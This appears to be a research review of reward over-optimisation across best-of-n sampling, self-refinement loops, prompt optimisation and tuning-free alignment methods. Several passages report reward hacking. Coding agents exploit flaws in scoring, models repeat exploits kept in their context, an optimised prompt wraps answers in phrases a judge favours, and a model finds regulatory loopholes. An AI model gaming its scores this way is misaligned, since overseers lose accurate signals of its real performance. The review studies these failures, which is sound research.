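### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

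√min(log M, K)

The argument treats alignment as choosing the best item from a collection. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is about σ·√(2 log N) above average. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and, in this model, carries no information about any others, so no policy using the data can do better in expectation than choosing the best of those 2M. The square-root law separately limits the gain to σ·√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues prove that some choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of it.

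More data therefore brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling the gain that 600 comparisons allow would take about 130 billion.

To test the rule, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The reference model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They also reweighted the same samples by the exponential of the proxy reward to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

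With error-free verdicts, a curve based on √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √M explained 80% and a straight line in M explained 57%. The advantage of √log M over log M was much smaller, at 99.2% against 99.0% for the same proxy. A statistical test did not distinguish these two fits, but it favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. Random errors that reversed about a third of the verdicts lowered the √log M fit to around 95–96%.

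The evidence is strong that the peak rises very slowly with more data, but weaker on the point at which distance from the reference model, rather than the amount of data, starts to limit it. Best-of-8,192 is 8 nats from the reference model, so if the rule is read literally, the peak should stop rising at about 3,000 comparisons, where log M reaches 8. It kept rising up to 300,000. The full theory can accommodate this by replacing log M with log(pM), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, but nobody has measured p. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), which a developer can't convert into a number of nats without knowing p.

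The rule also describes the highest gain that a given budget allows, so it levels off while Gao's curves turn down. A policy that uses its whole budget on a flawed proxy can end up well below that maximum. The experiment only selected and reweighted samples from an unchanged model, so it does not show whether trained policies follow the same rule.

Collecting comparisons in stages might work better than collecting them all in advance. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model on fresh responses k times, with each round covering an equal part of d. If α and β stayed the same in every round, the gold reward would rise by an extra β·d·log k. In the invented example, splitting 16 nats of reinforcement learning into two rounds would raise the gain from 1.41 to about 2.1. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became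 too short.

### Over-optimisation with unchanged weights

Best-of-n over-optimised in Gao's experiments without changing any weights. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy reward is often one that the proxy scores too highly, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

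Suppose a proxy ranks responses correctly except in its top 5%, where it is badly wrong. A single sample falls into this region one time in twenty. The sample the proxy scores highest out of 14 falls into it about half the time, and out of 50, about 92% of the time. A proxy that ranks 95% of responses correctly can therefore mislead best-of-50 selection on nearly every query.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that proxy and gold rewards agreed except among the highest-scoring responses, where one rose as the other fell. The average gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. They also ran a more realistic test, using a gold reward model trained on human preferences and 44-million-parameter proxies trained on labels from the gold model. For some proxies, a quarter of the labels were wrong.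 The reference model was a fine-tuned Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. Over-optimisation appeared in some of these runs too. In others the proxy was so poor that any selection made the responses worse, so n = 1 was best.

They also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, the average gold reward changes direction at most once as n increases. This is too broad. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward then rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and climbs to 0.95 at n = 300. The theorem does hold for best-of-n when gold reward rises with proxy reward up to some point and falls beyond it, which is the usual picture of over-optimisation.

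If the gold reward has only one peak, finding it is straightforward. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores to calculate the n at which the gold reward stops rising. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random, favouring higher-scoring ones. As with a KL penalty, the best setting is where gold and proxy reward no longer correlate among the selected responses. In the artificial case with errors in the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 onwards.

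A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random for each query. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty, and adjusting one parameter covers the whole trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. It raises the proxy reward efficiently, but the true reward still peaks and then falls, as with the other methods, so it also needs tuning.

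The tuning requires gold scores. Developers could obtain them once, for a sample of queries, from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every query. The setting would be right for that judge and for queries like those in the sample. If the judge makes the same errors as the proxy, the calibration will not detect them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, look for a method that doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. They start with a limit on what any method can do. If the proxy has an RMS error of ε under the reference model, and C is the coverage coefficient of a good policy, then in the worst case every method that samples from the model and scores the results falls short of that policy by at least

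¼ · √C · ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is a quarter of a point. Best-of-n can match the best achievable guarantee if n is well chosen and no response is too many times more likely under the good policy than under the reference model. If this likelihood ratio is only moderate on average, which is a weaker condition, best-of-n can fall further short. In both cases, its guarantee breaks down when n is too large.

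Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty of χPO without any training. With this penalty alone, a response's probability grows only in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds a cut-off. The algorithm draws many samples and accepts or rejects them so that the final response approximately follows this distribution. Past a certain point, more samples only improve the approximation, and the proxy reward stops rising. Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee in their framework and doesn't deteriorate as samples are added.

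Experiments on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism, using several reference models and an open reward model as the proxy. As n increased, best-of-n chose responses with higher proxy rewards, but its accuracy improved and then declined, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't decline. A developer still has to choose the strength of InferenceTimePessimism's penalty, and, like χPO, it can't correct a proxy that is wrong about common responses.

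The case against best-of-n depends partly on how the proxy's errors are measured. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest measure, which would make their bounds too pessimistic. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a proxy doubled every gold reward, its squared error could be huge, but its ranking error would be zero and best-of-n would always choose the best of the sampled responses. Khalaf and colleagues also cite earlier work in which best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate attainable at a given KL divergence.

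A low rate of ranking mistakes isn't enough to make a large n safe. Suppose the 1% of responses with the highest proxy rewards are actually the worst, and the proxy ranks everything else correctly. It would still rank 98% of random pairs correctly, far more than the roughly 72% that OpenAI's reward models achieved. Best-of-10 would return one of the bad responses about 10% of the time, and best-of-100 about 63% of the time. The proxy's overall accuracy is a reasonable guide to the result when n is modest, but when n is large, the result depends almost entirely on how accurate the proxy is for the responses it scores highest.

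### Synthetic gold rewards and people

A sample from Gao and colleagues' experiments shows how far a synthetic gold reward can be from a human one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which received a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer described a pothole and received a gold reward of 0.55, the highest of the three. The researchers note that single questions are much noisier than averages, though the averages are calculated from scores like these.

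The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its training data. Real RLHF has a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. People may choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to give that appearance a high score. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident or long answers, a policy whose answers become longer and more confident will seem to improve. The curves don't show this kind of over-optimisation, so they probably understate how much people would experience.

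The labels from Gao's gold model were also always consistent with each other, whereas human labellers often disagree. The random errors that Aouad and colleagues added make the test harder, but they tend to average out, unlike a bias that many people share.

Synthetic gold rewards could also exaggerate the harm. The gold model was trained on people's rankings of fairly ordinary responses, but heavy optimisation produces strange ones. Some of the fall in gold reward may therefore come from the gold model underrating text that people would have found acceptable. Without human ratings at the same distances, it is hard to tell whether the true peak comes earlier or later than the measured one.

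The GSM8K results avoid this difficulty because their gold measure is whether the answer is correct. They confirm that selecting among an unchanged model's responses can reduce real quality while the proxy reward rises. But most of what people want from a response can't be checked against a correct answer, and for that the evidence still depends on one model's judgement of another.

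## Controlled experiments: optimising a score through the context

A model can also optimise a score through its context, without changing its weights. It writes a response, an evaluator scores and criticises the response, and the model tries again with the earlier response and the feedback in its context. The evaluator is often the same model with a different prompt.

Best-of-n draws its responses independently, but in a refinement loop each attempt builds on the last. Best-of-5 can move a policy at most 0.81 nats from the reference model. Five rounds of revision have no such limit, because a later round can start from a draft the model would almost never write on its first attempt. If the evaluator has flaws, the loop may raise the score by exploiting them, without improving the response. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), distinguishes this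 kind of reward hacking, which happens during use, from reward hacking during training.

### Essays rewritten for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, checked such a loop against human graders. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the author, rewrote each essay, and another copy, the judge, gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. Five rounds of rewriting produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

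The researchers let each copy see either one or three previous rounds. This gave four combinations for each essay, for a total of 92 trajectories each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They hired 23 graders, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities. Three graders scored each essay using the same rubric as the judge. No grader saw two essays from the same trajectory, so none could give an essay credit for looking better than an earlier draft.

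With GPT-3.5, the judge and the graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the graders' and levelled off. The graders' scores fell in the last round, when the judge's were no longer rising, so the results show inflated scores more clearly than they show over-optimisation in the strict sense.

Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where the judge's scores and the graders' scores both kept improving. On the other parts, the graders' scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few. This may be because grammar has clearer rules than style or depth, so a judge is less likely to score it wrongly.

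GPT-4 also scored the intermediate essays too high, but the graders' scores were rising by the end. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

In one published trajectory, about a student who leads a choral speaking team, small changes to the essay were enough to raise its scores. The first rewrite mostly paraphrased the original, yet the judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The next changed some of the wording and added two sentences about what the student had learned, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge's score for detail fell from 9 to 7. Individual scores are noisy, so the averages are much better evidence.

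### What the judge had read

Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of the model score each essay without the dialogue. With GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human graders'. When given only the essays, the model could therefore assess them about as well as people did, so the dialogue must have inflated the judge's scores.

A plausible reason is that the dialogue contains the judge's earlier complaints, followed by a draft presented as fixing them. In ordinary text, praise usually comes next, so a language model may continue with a higher score whether or not the draft is better.

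In a refinement loop, the score depends on the history as well as the response, so it can rise even if the response stays the same. Gao's experiments instead used a fixed proxy, which always gave the same score to a given response.

Pan and colleagues offer another explanation. The author and judge are the same model, so they may misread the rubric in the same way and settle on an essay that both overrate. But the copy that saw the essays without the dialogue did not overrate them, so the shared misreading would have to depend on the dialogue.

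The results for different combinations of history partly support this. The judge's scores diverged from the graders' when the author and judge both saw one previous round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though they saw more text in total than when both saw one. Sharing the same history therefore seemed to matter more than its length. Pan and colleagues suspect that as the shared dialogue grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles become a smaller part of what each copy reads, so the copies become more alike.

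The evidence for this is limited. Each combination had only 23 trajectories, so the researchers could have missed a real gap. Finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another also doesn't prove that the settings differ. And if a judge becomes lenient from reading its own past feedback, a judge given three rounds of it should have inflated its scores whatever the author was given. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as author and judge, so we don't know whether using a different model as judge would have helped.

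Developers could score each draft with a new copy of the judge that hasn't seen the dialogue. This would remove the inflation caused by the history, but it might not prevent over-optimisation. In the experiment, the separate copy's scores never influenced the rewriting. If the author had rewritten its drafts to raise those scores, it might have found other flaws to exploit.

### Engagement and toxicity

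Another 2024 study, by Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, examined a different harm. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, it used a refinement loop to make tweets more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The study used simulated people rather than human graders.

The two studies define reward hacking differently. Jane Pan and colleagues compare the judge's and the graders' scores for essay quality, both based on the same rubric. Alexander Pan and colleagues include harmful side effects that the score was not meant to measure. The tweets may really have become more engaging. If so, a more accurate measure of engagement would not have prevented the harmful side effects.

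Whether the toxicity result counts as over-optimisation depends on the gold reward. If the gold reward is engagement alone, it may have risen throughout. If it also includes harm to readers, it may have fallen, but we can't tell without deciding how much engagement makes up for a given amount of toxicity.

### Later models

No one appears to have directly replicated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. This gap matters because GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either. Newer studies of related systems suggest that the problem persists, but that optimising a score doesn't always make it worse.

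Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang studied agents that repeatedly revise code after seeing how well it runs. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints the study as an earlier version of its own work. The study compared a proxy measure of performance with more realistic tests. The proxy improved without any real gain in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. These agents were optimising measured performance, so a loop can exploit a flawed score even when no language model is judging the result.

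*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models that exploit a flaw once almost always do so again when the history of earlier attempts stays in the context.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend. An automated process rewrote the software around an AI agent and selected new versions by a numeric grade. The researchers then tested the agents on 38 programming tasks of a kind the grade didn't cover. The original agent exploited flaws in the scoring on 55% of the tasks, a later version on 39% and the last on 32%. A human-designed agent did so on 39%. The researchers deliberately kept the score that an agent optimised during a task separate from the grade that decided which agents to keep, which may have helped. The decline amounts to only about nine tasks, and they couldn't tell which changes caused it.

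### Prompts optimised against a judge

Developers can also use feedback to improve a prompt they will reuse. A language model reads the system's attempts and the judge's criticism, then rewrites the prompt. The optimiser keeps the new version if it scores well on a set of questions.

Testing the prompt on new questions shows whether it works only on the old ones, but not whether it exploits an error the judge makes on all questions, as Wahi points out. A full test therefore also needs independent judges, preferably people.

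*TextReg* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) studies prompts that collect narrow rules. In its example, a prompt for counting objects gains an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables, which helps with one question and is useless for most others. The paper defines a prompt as overfitting when its error falls on the training questions but the gap between that error and its error on other kinds of question grows. A prompt that overfits by this definition can still improve on both. For example, if its error falls from 30% to 10% on the training questions and from 35% to 30% on the others, the gap grows from 5 to 20 points.

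*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimised prompt on a much larger set of new questions. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. GPT-5.5 rewrote the agent's two system prompts. The reward was zero for a wrong answer and otherwise depended on citation quality. Smaller OpenAI models judged whether each source was relevant and supported the claim.

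The optimiser produced six new versions and selected the best using 24 questions. On those questions, the winner raised the average reward by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 questions about other topics, it raised the reward by only 0.079. Two more runs gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the 500 questions, also smaller than the gains on the selection questions.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions and their answers. These copied answers can't explain the gap, because the 24 selection questions covered different topics from the training questions. They hardly helped even on the training questions, where the gain was 0.090.

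Lumer and colleagues think the most likely cause is the winner's curse. Their results imply that the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across questions, so an average over 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065. The gap of 0.123 is about twice that, which is plausible for the highest of several averages this noisy.

The optimised prompt still scored higher on new questions, so the judges' scores showed no over-optimisation. But the same judges scored both sets of questions, and the independent checks were small. One of the researchers labelled whether the source supported the claim in 48 claim-source pairs, and these labels matched the judge's about 80% of the time. The optimised prompt also scored higher with Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, but that check covered only 12 questions.

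Answer correctness is a more objective measure, because the check starts by looking for the expected text. On 200 new questions, the optimised prompt corrected 12 wrong answers and made 6 right ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the new errors came from an instruction in the prompt to put the answer first, which led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

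In a smaller experiment, Lumer and colleagues gave the optimiser a single score instead of separate feedback on each aspect of the citations. The reward rose by 0.040 on the selection questions but fell by 0.021 on 120 new ones. With separate feedback, it rose on both. The single-score result looks like over-optimisation, but it is the average of only two runs, and the fall is probably smaller than the sampling error.

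*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a clearer example of a prompt that exploited its judge. The agent had to find defects in contracts, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser changed the prompt so that the agent wrapped every explanation in stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The proxy reward therefore rose with no sign of real improvement, although quality didn't fall either.

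This is one engineer's account of systems he ran, not a controlled experiment. Each set of compliance questions had fewer than 20 cases. No number of cases below 20 gives both percentages, so the two pass rates may not cover the same cases.

A judge's prompt can overfit too. Wahi tuned the prompt of a judge that rated software quality until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of 15 code directories. The judge matched only 51.9% across all 54 directories, which implies about 41% for the 39 not used for tuning. Part of the drop may be due to the reference scores, which came from engineers for the 15 directories and from a model for the other 39.

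### Distance and a trained control

These experiments show that optimising through the context can inflate a score, but not whether it does less damage than training. To test that, Pan and colleagues would have needed to train a model against the same judge and have the same graders assess its essays.

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Lumer and colleagues report a KL divergence. Both used commercial models, which may not give enough access to measure it exactly. The divergence is also harder to measure for a refinement loop than for a fixed prompt, because every run has a different history.

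Suppose a model writes one of two essays, A and B, with equal probability, and the loop then makes it repeat whichever it wrote first. Given the history, the model is certain to write one particular essay, a divergence of 0.69 nats from its original behaviour. But over many runs, half of the final essays are still A and half are B, so the overall distribution hasn't moved. In general, averaging the divergence over histories gives an upper bound on how far the loop moves the model's responses. A researcher who compared that average with the divergence of a trained model could overstate the loop's relative drift.

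Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closest to a trained control in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built simulated settings in which a model earns a high score by doing well under a set of regulations, and checked whether it found loopholes that defeat the regulations' purpose. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same number of attempts with reinforcement learning as with repeated prompting. In 32 settings based on real regulations, the model found 61% of the known loopholes with reinforcement learning and 43% with repeated prompting. It found 54% when all the attempts were sampled at once without feedback, so feedback in the context didn't make the search more effective.

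In one setting, reinforcement learning reached a score 25 times as high as repeated prompting did. Wahi cautions against treating this ratio as a general measure of how much more training exploits a flawed reward than prompting does. Liu and colleagues also compared the methods after equal numbers of attempts, not at equal scores. Reinforcement learning may have found more loopholes only because it optimised the score further, and repeated prompting might have found as many if it had continued to the same score.

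## Direct comparisons of context-based alignment and fine-tuning

A complete comparison of context-based alignment and fine-tuning would measure how much each improves preferred behaviour, how far each moves the same starting model, how an independent judge rates the responses, and how general abilities change. Without all four measurements, a study can't establish whether context-based alignment causes less drift for the same gain.

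### Three examples against chat tuning

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL, their prompt of three sample answers and a general instruction, with tuned versions of the same pretrained models. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. They tested it on 1,000 instructions, of which 200 tried to elicit harmful responses. GPT-4 scored answers to the other 800 from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the 200 for safety. The average scores over all six aspects were:

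| Pretrained model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

On Llama-2-7B, nearly all of the gap between URIAL and the RLHF model came from safety, where they scored 4.29 and 5.00. Over the other five aspects, they averaged 4.34 and 4.36. The Mistral comparison is less relevant to over-optimisation because its tuned version received only supervised fine-tuning.

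Increasing the number of examples to eight fixed the safety problem, raising Llama-2-7B's safety score to 4.97, but every other score fell, including factuality (from 4.16 to 4.09) and depth (from 3.88 to 3.68). The drops are small, but they suggest that improving one aspect through the context can make others worse, as it can with training.

The judges were not fully independent of the prompt. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people liked the structure and tone of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they wrote URIAL's sample answers in a similar style. They then used the same two models as judges. When the prompt had plain examples and no general instruction, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18, and its factuality score was 3.56, compared with 4.16 with URIAL. URIAL's prompt may have drawn out more accurate answers, or GPT-4 may have found polished answers more believable. People who compared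 pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time, but polish may have swayed them too.

Lin and colleagues didn't run general capability benchmarks on the two kinds of model, but they give examples of knowledge that tuning seemed to damage. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that the name hadn't changed. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. These hand-picked cases don't show how often such failures happen. Lin and colleagues also caution that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

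*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs: Rethinking Alignment via In-Context Learning* measured KL divergence between the pretrained and tuned models at each position, but not between the pretrained model with and without the URIAL prompt. The results therefore show that URIAL scored similarly to RLHF, but not whether it shifted the model's output distribution less.

### Small average shifts and decisive early tokens

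People sometimes take the small token shifts that Lin and colleagues found as evidence that alignment barely changes a model. In three pairs of pretrained and tuned models, only 5–7% of the tuned model's tokens ranked below third in the pretrained model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was highest near the start of the response and fell as the response went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the pretrained model's top five.

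But the pretrained model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, and Lin and colleagues point out that the pretrained model can answer a question fluently once its response begins "Thank you for asking! The".

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a fixed opening raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B, a pretrained model, from 42% to 78% on a mathematics benchmark. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning got 75%. For Qwen3-14B, also a pretrained model, a different two-token opening raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version, but it made little difference to Qwen's results on a coding benchmark.

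Training had made the same openings more common. Olmo's probability of starting with its most effective opening rose from 14% to 65%, and Qwen's rose from 4% to 58%. When the pretrained Olmo continued openings written by the trained model, it reached the trained model's accuracy.

Accuracy depended on where the words were inserted. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave Olmo an accuracy of 69–71%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four gave only 23–30%, below the 38% it got in that test with no insertion. Response length alone doesn't explain the benefit, because some other openings made responses about twice as long as the effective one did, yet gave lower accuracy than no fixed opening.

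A count of changed tokens would miss this almost entirely, since the opening is only two tokens out of thousands. It could miss harmful changes for the same reason. If training makes a model more likely to open with agreement, the rest of a flattering response may still be probable under the original model, given that opening.

Comparing the total distances is harder. Forcing Olmo's opening moves it about 2 nats, and the rest of the response adds nothing, because the unchanged model writes it. For the trained model, the rise from 14% to 65% accounts for at least

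0.65 · log(0.65/0.14) + 0.35 · log(0.35/0.86) = 0.68 nats

Training therefore moved Olmo less than the fixed opening did, if we count only whether a response begins with those tokens. But the trained model also differs slightly from the original at later positions. An average difference of 0.0005 nats per token over 6,000 tokens would add 3 nats and reverse the ranking.

This experiment has an unusually good gold measure, since the answers are right or wrong. But the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, so the experiment isn't evidence about learned preferences. The researchers did use a proxy to choose the openings, which was how often 16 sampled answers to the same problem agreed. With only 20 candidate openings, that search had little opportunity to exploit a flaw in the proxy.

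### Using a context's effect as a reward

If a good prompt makes good responses more likely, the size of that increase can serve as a score. Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, base a tuning-free method on this idea. DPO treats the log-ratio between a trained policy and its reference model as an implicit reward. In-context DPO instead treats the model with examples in its context as the aligned policy, and the same model without them as the reference. In its simplest form, the score of a response y is

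s(y) = log[ model(y | examples, x) / model(y | x) ]

Suppose the model gives response A a probability of 0.02 with the examples and 0.005 without them, and response B probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04. A scores 1.39 and B scores 0.22. The method would choose A, even though B is more likely in both cases, because the examples raise A's probability by a larger factor. The same model generates the candidates and supplies the probabilities used to rank them, so the method needs no reward model or training.

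Song and colleagues report that in-context DPO beat several other tuning-free methods and was competitive with SFT and DPO. Better example retrieval and an upgraded scorer improved it further.

The formula has an awkward implication for drift. The average of s over the prompted model's responses is exactly D(prompted‖reference). For responses selected from that model's samples, the total distance is

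D(selected‖reference) = D(selected‖prompted) + average s of the selected responses

Selecting for a high s raises the second term, and the first is never negative, so the selection step cannot reduce the distance. The score also measures what the examples encourage, which may not be what people want. If every example ends with a cheerful summary, a response that ends the same way may score higher for that reason alone.

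*On-the-Fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of ratio while the model is generating text. The method, OPAD, puts a principle in the prompt, such as an instruction to act as a charming poet, and runs the model with and without it at every token. It then shifts probability further towards the tokens the principle favours. A setting, λ, penalises distance from the prompted model, so a lower λ allows a larger shift.

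Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the principle raises the probability of one from 30% to 60%. OPAD with λ = 1 would raise it further, to 84%, if we consider only the ratio at the current position. OPAD is tuning-free, but it isn't purely context-based, because it adjusts the probabilities directly as well as changing the prompt.

The researchers compared OPAD with PPO and DPO, starting from the same two instruction-tuned models. GPT-4 Turbo judged 400 pairs of responses for each comparison. These are the percentages that OPAD won and lost, with the rest being ties:

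| Task and starting model | Against PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Vicuna-7B | 39.8 won, 26.2 lost | 40.5 won, 19.8 lost |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 32.3 won, 19.3 lost | 35.8 won, 20.3 lost |
| Dialogue, Vicuna-7B | 35.8 won, 42.3 lost | 37.0 won, 36.8 lost |
| Dialogue, Mistral-7B | 26.3 won, 20.3 lost | 22.0 won, 16.8 lost |

The advantage on summaries is well beyond what chance would explain. On dialogue, each of the four differences is less than twice its standard error. OPAD also did better than only putting the principle in the prompt, for both models and on both tasks, so its results overstate what a prompt alone would achieve.

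The ranking of the two methods' summaries can depend on how quality is measured. GPT-4 Turbo rated OPAD's summaries above DPO's, but with Mistral, DPO's overlapped much more with human-written ones (0.27 against 0.18 on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording). We can't tell from the ROUGE scores which summaries were better, because ROUGE is crude and DPO had trained on human-labelled summaries.

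Zhu and colleagues also plotted the average KL divergence from Mistral at each token for both OPAD and PPO. The PPO model stayed close to Mistral at most positions, while OPAD was much further away, especially early in the response. This is direct evidence that a tuning-free method can move a model further than reinforcement learning does. They present the larger shift as a strength, because it shows that the model is responding to the principle. They derive OPAD from the idea of maximising the distance between the model's behaviour with and without the principle, on the assumption that the original behaviour is poor and the principle is right.

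OPAD also won more often than PPO on Mistral, so the two methods aren't compared at equal gain. PPO's distance depends on its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty would have let it move further. The plot doesn't include the prompt without the altered probabilities, which is the comparison we would most like to see.

Pushing OPAD harder eventually made the results worse, even though the model's weights stayed fixed. On requests for particular professional or literary styles, it beat ordinary prompting 55.5% to 7.3% at λ = 2 and 57.0% to 18.8% at λ = 1, but lost 39.0% to 48.8% at λ = 0.5, the strongest of the three settings. The pattern resembles the over-optimisation curves for training and best-of-n, although three settings are too few to locate a peak.

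### A prompt compiled from preference pairs

OPAD needs someone to write a principle. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, derive principles from preference data, so a prompt and a fine-tuned model can be based on the same data. One language model, the proposer, reads 20 preference pairs and suggests principles that would explain the choices. The system merges similar principles, tests them on other pairs, and ranks them by accuracy and how widely they apply. A language model then turns the best ones into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words, called a spec.

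They compared this prompt with DPO on seven datasets, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, as the starting point for both. DPO trained on 1,000 pairs, or 900 for the smallest dataset. GLM-5.1, a model from a different developer, judged responses to 100 new instructions for most datasets. The figures below are shares of comparisons won, excluding ties, with the best of three proposers for each dataset:

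| Dataset | Spec vs unchanged model | DPO vs unchanged model | Spec vs DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code correctness | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Factual humility | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Code security | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Therapy responses | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| General helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

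The average of 0.75 against DPO is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each dataset's proposer after seeing these results. With the same proposer for every dataset, the average was between 0.69 and 0.71, and the spec still beat DPO on all of them.

The spec failed most clearly on general helpfulness. The dataset covers all kinds of requests, and the spec won only 55% of comparisons with the unchanged model, which is compatible with no improvement. DPO won 70%. Krishnan and colleagues argue that such varied preferences don't fit into a short list of rules, whereas DPO can learn them without putting them into words. More preference pairs didn't help. In tests with 10 to 50 pairs, the spec at best roughly tied with DPO on this dataset. A longer prompt, or different prompts for different kinds of request, might do better.

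Specs let people read what the system has learned. The dataset for code correctness was made by inserting bugs into working code, and the resulting spec includes rules to spell variable names correctly and avoid typos in keywords. These rules probably reflect how the bad examples were made more than what programmers want from an assistant. A developer can spot such a rule and delete it, whereas with DPO a similar quirk would be hidden in the weights.

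### How far to trust the win rates

The three columns of the spec results are hard to reconcile. On technical questions, DPO had a win rate of 0.71 against the unchanged model, while the spec had 0.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the spec should then win about 44% of comparisons with DPO, but it won 83%. On average, the two methods improved on the unchanged model by almost the same amount, yet the judge strongly preferred the spec in direct comparisons.

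A single quality score for each response can't easily explain this pattern. The judge's verdicts may have depended on different features in different pairings. For 13–25% of instructions, depending on the dataset, the verdicts formed a cycle in which each of the three responses beat one of the others. Random verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time, and the judge did no better on general helpfulness.

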